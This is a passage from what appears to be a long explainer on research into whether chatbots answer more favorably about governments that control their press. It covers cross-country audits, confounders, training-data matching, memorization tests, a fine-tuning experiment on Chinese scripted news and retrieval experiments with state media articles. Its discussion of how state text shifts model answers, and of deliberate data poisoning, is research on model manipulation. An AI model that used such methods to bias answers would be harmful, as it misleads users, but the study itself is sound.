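The French model Mistral was the only one of the six that did not treat its developer's country more favorably than others. GPT-4 favored the United States in this relative sense even though it scored the country roughly 10 points below the index, because it was harsher on most other countries.

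DeepSeek is the clearest case, because it rated China nearly 20 points above the index. Compression can't explain the gap, since DeepSeek's line implies a score close to the index for a country with as little press freedom as China.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. DeepSeek's, for example, is 11.5 points in the main text but 26.5 in an appendix table. Alibaba's Qwen was relatively generous to the United States and the United Arab Emirates as well as to China. Each model has only one home country, so a smaller effect like GPT-4's could be an ordinary error. Counting how many of the other 179 countries GPT-4 misjudged by at least as much would show how unusual the effect is.

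### One imagined model, three audits

A model could describe every country accurately in English, repeat state media in the languages of unfree countries, and be willing to write a critical flyer about anyone. A two-language audit like that of Waight and colleagues would find a strong link between press freedom and favorability. The Oversight Board would find no refusals in either group, and Loaiza and colleagues would find that the model's ratings match the index. Both of these one-language studies would miss that the model misleads users in dozens of languages.

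Suppose the developer trains the model to refuse, in any language, to write flyers about rulers whom local law protects from insult. The Board would find a large gap between the two groups. The press freedom questionnaire and the two-language audit would give the same results as before, because neither includes flyer requests. Adding them to the two-language audit would hardly help, because the model would refuse in both languages.

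The two-language audit would also miss a model that praised its developer's government equally in every language. That praise could show up in the questionnaire as a home-country effect, and in the Board's opinion questions as an unusually high rate of favorable answers, like DeepSeek-V3's for China.

Auditors could combine the two designs by requesting flyers about Thailand and the United Kingdom in both Thai and English. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests about Thailand in English and 50% in Thai, and 0% of requests about the United Kingdom in English and 5% in Thai. Switching to Thai then raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points for Thailand and 5 for the United Kingdom. The 15-point difference is the part of the language effect specific to Thailand, which neither design could measure alone.

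## What a correlation across countries says about causes

Waight and colleagues call the result of their 37-country audit "correlational", meaning it doesn't show on its own that state control of the media biases chatbots' answers. To argue that state control has this effect, they rely on an account of how models learn and on separate evidence from China. They also have to address other differences between free and unfree countries that could produce the same pattern.

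### From media control to chatbot answers

In simplified form, the causal argument is:

1. Where a government controls the media, more of the web text in the country's language favors the government.
2. Models trained on that text learn to describe the government as the text does.
3. When a model answers in a language, it draws mainly on text in that language.
4. So the less free a country's press is, the more favorable the answers in its language are, compared with answers in English.

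The correlation across countries tests only the argument's conclusion. If the auditors had found no correlation, they would have had to give up a premise or find an opposite influence that hid the effect. The correlation they found is weaker evidence for the premises than its absence would have been against them, because the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false.

For most countries, the audit assumes that web text favors the government more where the press is less free. It relies on press freedom scores, which describe journalists' working conditions, not how much pro-government text is online. A government can silence newspapers without publishing much itself. Removing criticism could still tilt the text in the government's favor, but measuring how much would require examining the text. Waight and colleagues did this for China, but not for the 37 countries.

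Other researchers have tested whether models take on the political positions of their training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. A language model labeled whether each political document supported or opposed eight policies, such as stricter limits on migration. For each policy, the score of the training data was

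stance = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

The researchers then measured the models' own positions by asking them to agree or disagree with statements about the same policies. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88, but with only eight policies, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.46 to 0.98. All the documents were in English, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model learns about one government from texts in two languages.

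The vaccine audit gives some support to the premise that answers draw mainly on text in the same language, since GPT-4o was more likely to give a country's own schedule if few other countries used its language. But this premise could stop being true. Waight and colleagues point out that companies could have their chatbots translate every question into English behind the scenes. The gap between languages would then disappear even if state media still influenced the model, so finding no correlation in a future audit wouldn't prove that the influence had ended.

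The argument also depends on an unlisted assumption that nothing else about unfree countries makes the answers in their languages more favorable.

### Does post-training work differently in each language?

Much of the text that developers use in post-training is in English. Suppose post-training teaches a model to be frank about repressive governments in English but has less effect in Kazakh. The model's answers about Kazakhstan would then be milder in Kazakh than in English. The same weakness in Swedish would matter less for answers about Sweden, where there is less repression to describe. Uneven post-training could therefore produce a correlation between press freedom and the gap between local-language and English answers.

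A referee for *Nature* found the results of Waight and colleagues unsurprising, since models are known to reflect their training data. The researchers replied that post-training could well have erased differences between languages, because a model uses much of the same internal machinery for all of them. They cited research in which training a model to avoid toxic answers also worked in other languages. They also suspected that the values companies teach their models are generally unfriendly to authoritarian governments, in which case post-training works against the pattern they found.

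In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) gave 15 models 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties. The statements were in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Only six models answered consistently enough across wordings to allow a comparison between languages, and those six showed few significant differences in opinion. One exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

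The researchers then trained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1, to take more left-wing or more right-wing positions. They used statements from English-language party manifestos, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. When they trained a model toward the left, for example, the preferred answers agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones. The training was entirely in English, but the models' positions shifted by similar amounts in all five languages. After the training toward the right, however, Llama's positions on the welfare state differed significantly between languages.

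If English post-training carries over to Kazakh as well as it did to Italian, uneven post-training can't explain much of the gap between languages. That assumption is very uncertain, because the five languages Weeber and colleagues tested all have plenty of training text, and the statements they used were about policies, not about whether a ruler is a dictator. They could not identify why the opinions carried over, and they note that languages such as Chinese and Arabic might behave differently.

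The study's finding is also a problem for the state-media argument. If a model's opinions are nearly the same in every language, it is unclear why its answers about Turkey's government would be more favorable in Turkish. A plausible reply is that the press is fairly free in the main countries where people speak the five languages, so the texts may not differ enough to cause a gap. The study's results are therefore consistent with both explanations.

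A better test would be to audit an open multilingual model before and after post-training. A gap that exists before post-training must come from pretraining. Before post-training, the model may not answer questions reliably, but auditors could have it complete sentences such as "The courts in Kazakhstan are" in both languages. Ceron and colleagues compared models this way for policy positions and found that the match with the training text was already present in most models before post-training.

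Differences in outright refusals are easier to rule out as an explanation, at least for recent models, because the 2026 rerun excluded refusals and still found a strong correlation. Evasive answers that the auditors' program missed might still contribute to it.

### How scarce training text could produce the whole correlation

A model trained on little Turkmen text may give vague, polite answers in Turkmen but name jailed journalists in English. A judge would pick the Turkmen answers as more favorable even if state media had no influence on them. If the languages of unfree countries tend to have less text online, favorability will correlate with press freedom. The eight invented countries in the table show this pattern.

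| Country | Press freedom | Training text in its language | Favorability share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Little | 66% |
| B | 30 | Little | 64% |
| C | 40 | Little | 64% |
| D | 50 | Little | 66% |
| E | 50 | Plenty | 51% |
| F | 60 | Plenty | 49% |
| G | 70 | Plenty | 49% |
| H | 80 | Plenty | 51% |

The correlation between press freedom and the favorability share is −0.79. The best-fitting straight line is

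share = 73.6 − 0.32 × press freedom

An auditor who stopped here might conclude that a loss of 10 points of press freedom raises the share by about 3 percentage points. But countries D and E have the same press freedom, and their shares differ by 15 points. To take the amount of text into account, the auditor can fit

share = *a* + *b* × press freedom + *c* × text

where text is 1 if there is plenty and 0 if there is little. The best fit has *a* = 65, *b* = 0 and *c* = −15. Among countries with similar amounts of text, press freedom makes no difference, so the amount of text accounts for the whole correlation. If press freedom had been the cause, D and E would have had similar shares, and *b* would have stayed well below zero.

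In the real countries, scarce online text and low press freedom do not always go together. Estonian and Icelandic have little text online, but Estonia and Iceland have a free press. Vietnamese and Turkish have plenty of text, but the press in Vietnam and Turkey is less free. If scarce text were the whole explanation, Estonian answers would look about as favorable as Turkmen ones. But Estonia is in the freest band, where the target-language answers were on average no more favorable than the English ones. Vague answers should also have made the United States look good in Turkmen, but answers to the placebo questions generally did not show this pattern.

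The China audit is also evidence against weak language skills as the cause. Each company's more capable model showed the larger gap. Judges picked the Chinese answer about China in 88.2% of comparisons for Claude Opus and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and in 84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. If poor Chinese caused the gap, the more capable models should have had smaller gaps. But Chinese has far more training text than Turkmen, so the same may not hold for languages with the least training text.

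Scarce training text could also strengthen the effect of state media, rather than being a competing explanation for the correlation. Waight and colleagues expect a government's influence to be strongest in languages that are underrepresented in the training data, presumably because there is little other text to dilute its messages. Weeber and colleagues expect nearly the opposite, that models are unlikely to behave differently in a language with little training text than they do in English. If Weeber and colleagues are right, shares in such languages would be close to 50%, whatever the government publishes.

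Auditors could test these ideas by sorting countries by both press freedom and amount of text. If a scarcity of text has an effect on its own, it should raise the share in Iceland as well as in Turkmenistan. If it strengthens the influence of state media, it should raise the share only where the government controls the press. If models rely on what they learned in English, the shares for Iceland and Turkmenistan should both be close to 50%, and Vietnam's should be higher.

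### Adjusting for text and wealth

Waight and colleagues report eight kinds of robustness check for the 37-country audit, such as changing the judge or the comparison language, but none adjusts for the amount of training text or for national wealth. The V-Dem measures describe what governments do or can do, not how much text exists, though the referee who suggested them hoped they would help account for the amount of online content in each language.

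The missing adjustment would be fairly easy to make. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows how much text in each language their models were trained on, but Common Crawl publishes the share of its pages in each language. Income per person and the audit data are also public.

The result would still need careful interpretation. In the invented table, press freedom and the amount of text have a correlation of 0.80. When two explanations overlap that much, it is harder to tell their effects apart, and the standard error of *b* grows by a factor of

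1 ÷ √(1 − 0.80²) ≈ 1.67

A real effect of press freedom could therefore lose its statistical significance after the adjustment simply because 37 countries provide too little information.

Adjusting for the amount of text can also remove part of the effect auditors want to measure. If censorship drives writers offline, press control reduces the amount of text, so comparing only countries with similar amounts would hide some of the effect of press control. But if poverty causes both scarce text and weak press freedom, the same adjustment removes a false pattern. The calculation is the same in both cases, and auditors can't tell from the data which one applies. This is why *Causal interpretation of estimated associations in regression models* (2020) argues that analysts must state their causal assumptions before they read a coefficient as an effect, and recommends drawing them as a diagram.

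Seawright (2011) is more pessimistic about regressions on data that researchers observe but don't control, partly because different plausible sets of adjustments can give different results. He considers such regressions better suited to describing facts and discovering puzzles than to finding causes. The 37-country correlation is a good example, since it revealed a pattern that needs an explanation.

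### Wealth, region and type of government

Rich countries tend to have a freer press than poor ones, and they also differ in education, internet use and how much foreign reporters write about them. Any of these could affect chatbots' answers. Wealth and press freedom are hard to separate in this sample because it contains no rich country with a tightly controlled press. The exclusivity rule leaves out the Gulf monarchies, which are the obvious candidates.

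Nepal, Haiti and Ukraine are useful exceptions because they are poorer than Turkey and Kazakhstan but have more press freedom. If wealth drives the correlation, the three poorer countries should have higher favorability shares, but if press control drives it, Turkey and Kazakhstan should. Five countries can't settle the question, but a clear result in either direction would be informative.

Region overlaps with press freedom even more, which is why the correlation within Europe and within Asia is worth calculating.

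The type of government is the hardest factor to separate from press freedom, because control of the press is part of what makes a government authoritarian. Comparing India with Vietnam may help, since both are in the lowest band for press freedom, but India holds competitive elections and Vietnam is a one-party state. If chatbots' answers depend on the type of government and not on the press, the share should be much higher for Vietnam.

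Following one country over time would avoid many of these problems. Turkey's government closed many media outlets after a coup attempt in 2016, and Common Crawl's archive contains web pages from before and after. Researchers could further train one copy of a small model on Turkish pages from before the closures and another copy on the same amount of Turkish text from after them, then compare the two models' answers about Turkish institutions. The language and region would be the same for both. Other things in Turkey also changed, including the economy, so the researchers would need a comparison country where the press stayed about as free.

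### Do people mean what they write?

Much of the favorable text in a language may come from people who sincerely approve of their government. Others may write favorably, or avoid politics, because criticism is dangerous. A model would learn from both kinds of text even if its training data included no state newspapers. In their work on China, Waight and colleagues say their main task is to separate the influence of state media from that of such general sentiment.

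If sincere approval is the cause, favorability should follow a government's popularity. Answers should be favorable in the language of a free country with a popular government, and less favorable where an unpopular government controls the press. Auditors could compare favorability with opinion polls, though people in unfree countries may hide their views from pollsters too. Auditors could also ask about food, sports or landscapes. National pride should make target-language answers more favorable on these subjects as well, while state media should most affect answers about leaders and institutions.

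In the training experiment on China, news scripted by the state shifted a small model's answers more than other Chinese text did. This suggests that state text has more effect per document, but it doesn't show a larger total effect, since the web contains far more text from other sources.

Self-censorship is only partly a rival explanation, because it is also a result of state control. A blogger who leaves out criticism for fear of arrest makes the training text more one-sided, even if no official tells the blogger what to write. Developers who want to fix the problem can try to filter state newspapers out of the training data, but filtering can't restore criticism that people never wrote.

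### Harsh English text and harsh news at home

The favorability share compares two answers, so it can rise because the target-language answer is more favorable or because the English one is less favorable. English-language coverage of unfree countries may be unusually critical, either from hostility or because there is more to criticize. In free countries, journalists often report bad news about their own governments, which could make the target-language answers for those countries less favorable.

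In the next table, a perfect judge rates each answer from 0 (very unfavorable) to 100 (very favorable). The figures are invented.

| Cause | Free country, target language | Free country, English | Unfree country, target language | Unfree country, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise in the unfree country's language | 50 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| Harsh English coverage of the unfree country | 50 | 50 | 50 | 35 |
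| Critical news in the free country's language | 35 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In every row, the gap between the target language and English is 15 points more favorable for the unfree country. An audit that only compares answers in pairs would probably find the same downward slope in all three cases, but rating each answer separately would show the difference between them.

The pattern mostly held with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language, so harsh English coverage alone is unlikely to be the cause. But English and Spanish could share a slant, for example because newspapers in both languages use the same international news agencies. Auditors could check this by also asking about Turkmenistan in languages such as Japanese, Polish and Indonesian. If English coverage is unusually harsh, the English answers should be harsher than those in the other languages.

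Critical news in free countries can explain part of the slope for the GPT models but not for the Claude models. The Claude models showed little difference between languages for the freest countries, so their slope must come mainly from less free countries.

Even for the GPT models, critical news is one way the media shape chatbots' answers. If it were the main cause, the audit would still show an effect of press freedom, but the main conclusion would be that a free press makes chatbots more critical, not that state control makes them more flattering.

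### Inference to the best explanation

Waight and colleagues treat the country correlation as only part of their case. They write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own" and that each piece has other possible explanations. They claim that state control of the media explains the results of all six of their studies better than anything else does. For this kind of reasoning, they cite *What good is a regression?*, a 2025 article by Arthur Spirling and Brandon Stewart. Stewart also worked on the audit.

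A doctor who sees a rash, a fever and a recent tick bite infers Lyme disease because it would account for all three. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that people often reason this way in science and everyday life, but they still dispute its exact form and whether it is justified. The conclusion is never certain because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton notes, a hypothesis can be false even when the data are correct.

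A standard formula from probability theory shows what the country correlation adds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if state media is the cause ÷ probability of the result if the rival is the cause)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability of finding a strong correlation is 90% if state media is the cause, 75% if wealth is, and 1% if there is no real pattern. Finding one then multiplies the odds of state media relative to no real pattern by 90, but the odds of state media relative to wealth by only 1.2. The correlation is therefore strong evidence of a real pattern, but weak evidence that state media rather than wealth causes it.

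The China studies matter because several rival explanations don't predict their results. For example, differences in wealth between countries can't explain why training a model on state-scripted news makes its answers more favorable to China's government. But the studies cover only one country, which has an unusually powerful system for coordinating its media. To apply their results to other countries, Waight and colleagues have to assume that governments with strong media control get their messages into the news in similar ways. That may be true of Turkmenistan and Vietnam, but it is less obvious for India, where some of the pressure on journalists comes from private owners and mobs.

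The best-known objection to inference to the best explanation is that the best available explanation may still be a bad one. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* traces this worry to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who pointed out that we may have no reason to think any of the explanations we have considered is true. In an audit, the real cause could be something nobody has thought to measure, such as a quirk of machine translation that is common in Central Asian languages.

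Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, replies that the objection works only against careless versions of the rule. In his version, researchers may infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available ones, and they usually have those beliefs only late in an inquiry. The published checks don't directly address two easily available explanations, scarce training text and national wealth, so by Davey's standard it is too early to infer the cause from the country correlation.

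Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, rejects inference to the best explanation and contrasts it with inference to the *only* explanation, in which the evidence has eliminated the alternatives. By that standard, tests that can rule out an explanation, such as auditing a model before post-training, would be more useful than further results that fit the state-media account.

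Choosing one explanation also works better for diagnosing a patient, who usually has one disease, than for explaining a chatbot's answers, which can reflect state media, fear, scarce text and harsh English coverage all at once. State media could be the most important cause and still account for less than half of the slope. Auditors who want to know how much it contributes need to estimate the size of each effect.

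### Influence without intent

Even if state media do make chatbots' answers more favorable to governments, it does not follow that those governments meant to influence chatbots. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". Governments wrote their messages to persuade people, and the models learned from those messages because they were on the web.

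The timing fits this view. Much of the original four models' training text was written before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and few officials would have had chatbots in mind before then. State outlets also had ordinary reasons to publish a lot of free text. They want as many readers as possible, and they don't depend on subscriptions, so they have less need for the paywalls that many independent newspapers use.

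The researchers compare the process to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text to change how a model behaves, but they note that their mechanism doesn't require intent. The correlation across countries can't show whether anyone intended to influence models, because a model learns the same thing from an article whether its author wrote it for people or for web crawlers. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as leaked instructions or a network of websites that publish thousands of articles but have almost no human visitors.

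Governments have influenced models' answers by accident and could now start to do so deliberately. The *Nature* paper warns that they have an incentive to shape the text that models learn from. To detect such a change, auditors will need to repeat the same questions over several years and look for jumps in favorability that changes in press freedom do not explain.

Intent also affects what developers can do. If a website was built to manipulate chatbots, they can remove it from the training data and lose little useful information. They would lose more by removing every government-controlled newspaper, because in some languages those papers supply much of the available news, including reports on floods, exam dates and new laws.

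## Tracing the influence of state media through training data and search

For China, Waight and colleagues investigated the steps between a government's control of the press and a chatbot's answers, which a correlation across countries leaves out. They looked for government text in training data, tested whether commercial models had learned it, and trained a small model on it to see how its answers changed. Other researchers have since measured how much of the web's text in each language comes from state media, and how often chatbots cite state outlets when they search the web.

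### Matching web pages to government scripts

China's government sometims sends newspapers a finished article and directs them to print it. In earlier work, some of the same researchers identified about 530,000 articles that commercial and party newspapers probably printed this way between 2012 and 2022. Waight and colleagues added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They call the two collections "state-coordinated media", meaning news that a government has scripted or selected for distribution.

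They searched for this text in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part contains 189 million documents. To compare a web page with an article, they split both into overlapping sequences of five words. People who write independently about the same event share many words but few five-word sequences. If no sequence repeats within a document, the measure works out as

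similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in the article × sequences on the page)

The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. An article of 404 words has 400 sequences and a page of 904 words has 900, so the two would match if they shared at least 0.2 × √(400 × 900) = 120 sequences, which is the number in a single copied passage of 124 words.

Two research assistants read a sample of pairs to check this cutoff. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 85.6% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

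About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. Pages that mention soccer or the weather matched at about that rate. For pages with political keywords, such as the names of leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. In the same comparison with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles, only 0.13% of the documents matched.

Only 12.2% of the matching pages came from a known government or news website, so a developer who filtered out all such sites would leave most of this text in the training data. Most of the matching pages shared sections of an official text instead of reprinting it in full, and many combined unrelated content.

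A match doesn't show whether a page agrees with the text it matches. An essay that quotes a long passage from a party document to attack it would also match. The method misses paraphrases and can't detect criticism that censors removed. It also shows only what is in an open dataset, not what OpenAI or Anthropic used for training.

### Completing official phrases

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models could complete official phrases. A model that can complete a long, distinctive phrase almost word for word was probably trained on it.

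The researchers selected the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web pages. Many are party formulas, such as a string of slogans that includes the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences". They gave each model the first ten words, set the temperature to zero, and compared the continuation with the real ending:

normalized edit distance = character changes needed ÷ length of the longer text

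A change means inserting, deleting or replacing one character. The researchers counted a phrase as memorized if the result was below 0.4, which allows at most seven changes between two 20-character endings.

Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases. A stricter limit of 0.2 roughly halved the rates. The models did no better on common phrases from other Chinese web pages, such as the legal notices that news sites attach to articles. Waight and colleagues later repeated the test on newer models and got similar results.

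Some phrases are easy to complete without having memorized any particular text. Most people can continue "once upon a" even if they have forgotten every fairy tale they read. To check whether official phrases are simply more predictable, the researchers looked up each ten-word opening in about 9.5 million web pages and calculated the entropy of its endings:

entropy = −Σ *p* × log *p*

Here *p* is the share of occurrences with a particular ending. Entropy is 0 if the opening always has the same ending, and it rises as the endings become more numerous and more evenly spread. The median entropy was 0.84 for official phrases and 0.002 for the others, so the official phrases were harder to guess.

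A model could still have learned a slogan from pages that repeat it, without being trained on any state news articles. The researchers therefore tested three-sentence passages from articles that many newspapers had printed. The supplement lists 50 passages that a model reproduced closely. For example, Claude Opus completed a passage from a 2015 report by the state news agency Xinhua about an interest rate cut, including both new rates.

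This makes it very likely that state-coordinated text was in the commercial training data. It doesn't show how much was there, because models can recite only a small part of what they were trained on. It also doesn't show that the text affected the opinions models express, since a model can recite a party slogan and still describe China as a dictatorship.

### Training a model on scripted news

The most direct test of influence is to change the training text and see whether the answers change. Waight and colleagues did this with Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Its training data included very little Chinese text, so it had probably learned almost nothing from Chinese state media.

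The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers gave separate copies of the model additional pretraining on scripted news, other news from state-controlled papers, or general Chinese web text. Each copy received up to 64,000 passages.
2. They saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 passages.
3. They trained every version, along with the original model, to follow instructions, using the same 6,706 examples, mostly in English.
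4. They asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o then judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favorable to China.

The win rate is the percentage of questions on which the judge picked the version with additional training. A rate of 50% means the training made no difference. After training on only 6,400 passages of scripted news, the win rate was almost 80%, with a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points for 144 questions.

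All three kinds of text made the model more favorable to China, but scripted news had the strongest effect. This comparison helps separate the effect of government messaging from that of the generally warmer tone of Chinese text about China. The table summarizes two of the published examples, from versions of the model trained on all 64,000 passages.

| Additional training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
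|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | Yes, to a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democratic country | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Other state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
| General web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads it | Yes, under a multi-party system |

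The answers don't always follow the overall ranking. On elections, the model trained on other state-controlled news was the most critical, while the one trained on general web text wrongly implied that parties compete for power.

The researchers matched the scripted and other news articles by topic, year and length, so the scripted articles' stronger effect can't come simply from one set having more political news. But the topic categories were so broad that "local politics" could cover both a party meeting and a dispute over a bus route. The stronger effect may be partly due to the events the scripted articles covered rather than the government having written them.

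The margin of error also covers only the choice of questions, and a second training run on the same text could give a somewhat different result. But the pattern held when the researchers trained fewer parameters and when they repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one run.

Training on scripted news also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer written characters with the simplified Chinese training text. It was smaller in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. English answers also shifted somewhat. If state media make a model's answers much more favorable in Chinese and slightly more favorable in English, an audit that uses English as the comparison language will understate the total effect.

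### Does the experiment resemble commercial training?

A referee for *Nature* objected that the experiment poorly imitates how companies train models. Commercial developers mix text from a huge range of sources, the referee argued, and government messaging is a small part of the Chinese text, alongside neutral and opposing views. Waight and colleagues had trained a fairly small model almost entirely on propaganda, so the referee found it unsurprising that the model's answers came to resemble that propaganda.

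The researchers agreed that the experiment is only suggestive, because nobody outside the companies can reproduce their training. But they disputed two of the referee's points. They replied that state-coordinated text makes up a fairly large part of the open dataset's material on sensitive subjects such as leaders and institutions. They also said that they had trained models on other newspapers and general web text. All of this training came before they taught the models to follow instructions, so propaganda was not the last thing the models saw.

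The reply answers part of the objection. The comparison between texts shows that scripted news has more effect than the same amount of other Chinese news. But the additional pretraining in the scripted condition used only scripted news, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be if that news were mixed with other text.

The order of training adds to the problem. New training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese news after its original pretraining, when that text could have an unusually large influence. A commercial model's training data may include the same articles at any point among trillions of words.

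Extensive post-training in Chinese could weaken the effect further. When the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese, the additional pretraining on all three kinds of text had less effect on the answers. But commercial models still gave more favorable answers about China in Chinese than in English, so post-training evidently hasn't removed the whole difference between languages.

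A follow-up experiment could test dilution without any company's data by mixing scripted articles into other Chinese text at the rates found in CulturaX. At 1.64%, a model would have to train on about 390,000 passages, roughly six times as many as in the original runs, to include 6,400 scripted ones. At 24%, the highest rate for any political keyword, it would need only about 27,000. If the win rate for the diluted text still exceeded that for the same mix without scripted articles, the referee's objection would be much weaker.

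### Vaccine schedules as an exact test

The vaccine audit by Waight and colleagues tested for a similar influence in answers that can be checked exactly. For countries whose vaccination schedule differs from the American one, GPT-4o gave the vaccination age on the national schedule about twice as often when almost all of the language's speakers lived in that country as when only 60% did.

The pattern remained when the researchers kept only one country per language and when they left out doses for children over a year old. This suggests that official text can influence answers even if it isn't propaganda. The audit also shows that American text can easily outweigh local text. When a country's schedule differed from the American one on a dose, Claude Opus still gave the American age 50.8% of the time, and GPT-4 68.8% of the time.

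But the effect of language exclusivity could have another explanation. The prompt didn't name a country, so the language was the model's only clue to where the child lived. A question in Icelandic almost certainly concerns Iceland, while one in German could concern Germany, Austria or Switzerland. So even a model that had learned every country's schedule from English tables could do better in exclusive languages.

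Auditors could rule this out by naming the country in the question and asking in both English and the local language. If the model gives Iceland's schedule more often in Icelandic, Icelandic text probably contributes to the answer. If it gives the schedule equally often in English, the original result may have come from the model guessing the user's location. The 37-country audit doesn't have this ambiguity because its questions name the country or its leaders.

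### How much text comes from state media

The China studies can't show whether other governments' messages are common enough in training data to matter. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, published in October 2026, provides some of the missing evidence. Its researchers searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training datasets drawn from Common Crawl, for pages from known state media websites. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million when articles that appear in more than one crawl are counted only once.

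The researchers labeled outlets as controlled or independent using State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets' funding, ownership and editorial independence. The BBC, for example, is independent, while Russia's RT is controlled.

| Language | Web pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
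| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% |

In Turkmen, the share from state media is 8.3%, mostly from controlled outlets. The figure is similar for Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, although Turkmenistan and Norway are at opposite ends of the press freedom ranking. The outlets' independence, and not only the amount of state media, must therefore help explain why chatbots treat the two governments differently.

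State media that publish in a language also don't necessarily belong to a country where people speak it. Hausa is spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, but foreign public broadcasters such as the BBC publish in it, which probably explains why so few Hausa pages come from controlled outlets. Since 2025, State Media Monitor has classed the U.S. government's international broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, as controlled. Their articles often criticize the governments of the countries they cover, so text from a "controlled" outlet may make a model less favorable to the local government.

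In Chinese, only 0.2% of pages came from state media websites. Waight and colleagues found a higher share, 1.64%, but their method also counts official text that has spread to other websites. Only about an eighth of their matching pages in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, and an eighth of 1.64% is about 0.2%. The close agreement is partly luck, since the datasets and lists of websites differ, but it suggests that counting by website can greatly understate how far official text spreads.

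English, the comparison language, contains state media too. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of English state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%, while state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. Controlled outlets therefore grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages. Much of the recent jump to 93% occurred because independent broadcasters' pages largely disappeared from the crawls. The broadcasters had probably blocked the programs that collect text for the crawls.

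Auditors could now test the proposed mechanism across countries more directly by replacing the press freedom score with the share of each language's web text that comes from outlets its home government controls. If state media cause the tilt, this measure should help predict the favorability share even among countries with similar press freedom. Text matching would improve the test because it also finds official text on other websites.

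### When a chatbot searches the web

State media can also influence a chatbot's answer through web search, even if it was not in the training data. The chatbot turns the user's question into search queries, retrieves pages and adds their text to the prompt before it answers. A question in Turkish will often retrieve pages in Turkish, so answers can differ between languages because the chatbot found different sources.

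Auditors can separate the influence of training data from that of search by choosing which articles a model receives. If the model gets the same articles with the Turkish and English versions of a question, any difference between the answers can't come from different search results. If auditors keep the question the same and change only the articles, any difference between the answers comes from the articles.

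The state media researchers ran an experiment of the second kind using BorderLines, the set of questions about disputed territories. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered 720 questions with no documents, with Wikipedia articles or with state media articles. In one condition, a question in Russian came only with articles from Russian state outlets. In another, the model could receive articles from the state media of every country claiming the territory.

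Articles from one country's outlets shifted answers toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest when the articles were in English, even though the questions were in the claimants' own languages. For Llama and the open model Command-R, the relative tilt exceeded 100%. The tilt would be 100% if a model named the controlling country in 80% of answers in that country's language and 40% in its rivals' languages. English-language state media may argue a government's case more forcefully because they address foreigners, or English text may influence models more. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

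Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages but less accurate by the researchers' standard. But that standard came from Wikipedia, so models that received Wikipedia articles had an advantage.

This experiment is strong evidence that retrieved articles can change answers, because the model and the question stayed the same. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers supplied the state media articles themselves, whereas a commercial search system selects from many sources.

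### Which outlets chatbots cite

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) measured how concentrated news ownership is in 77 countries and compared outlets' web traffic with the number of times AI systems cited them. It took its labels for state-controlled outlets from State Media Monitor.

The largest set of citations came from mostly English prompts to five systems, including ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, and showed no clear preference for state-controlled outlets. For questions in other languages, Carragher used Search Arena, a collection of real users' conversations with AI systems that search the web. When people asked in a country's national language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. This comparison covers 16 of the 77 countries.

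A higher share in the national language doesn't mean that the systems favored state media over what people there actually read. To test that, the study calculated

citation ratio = state outlets' share of citations ÷ their share of news traffic

For all 16 countries together, the ratio was 1.01, so the systems cited state-controlled outlets almost exactly in proportion to their traffic. They cited commercial outlets with similar traffic less often, at a ratio of 0.61.

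The results for individual countries vary widely:

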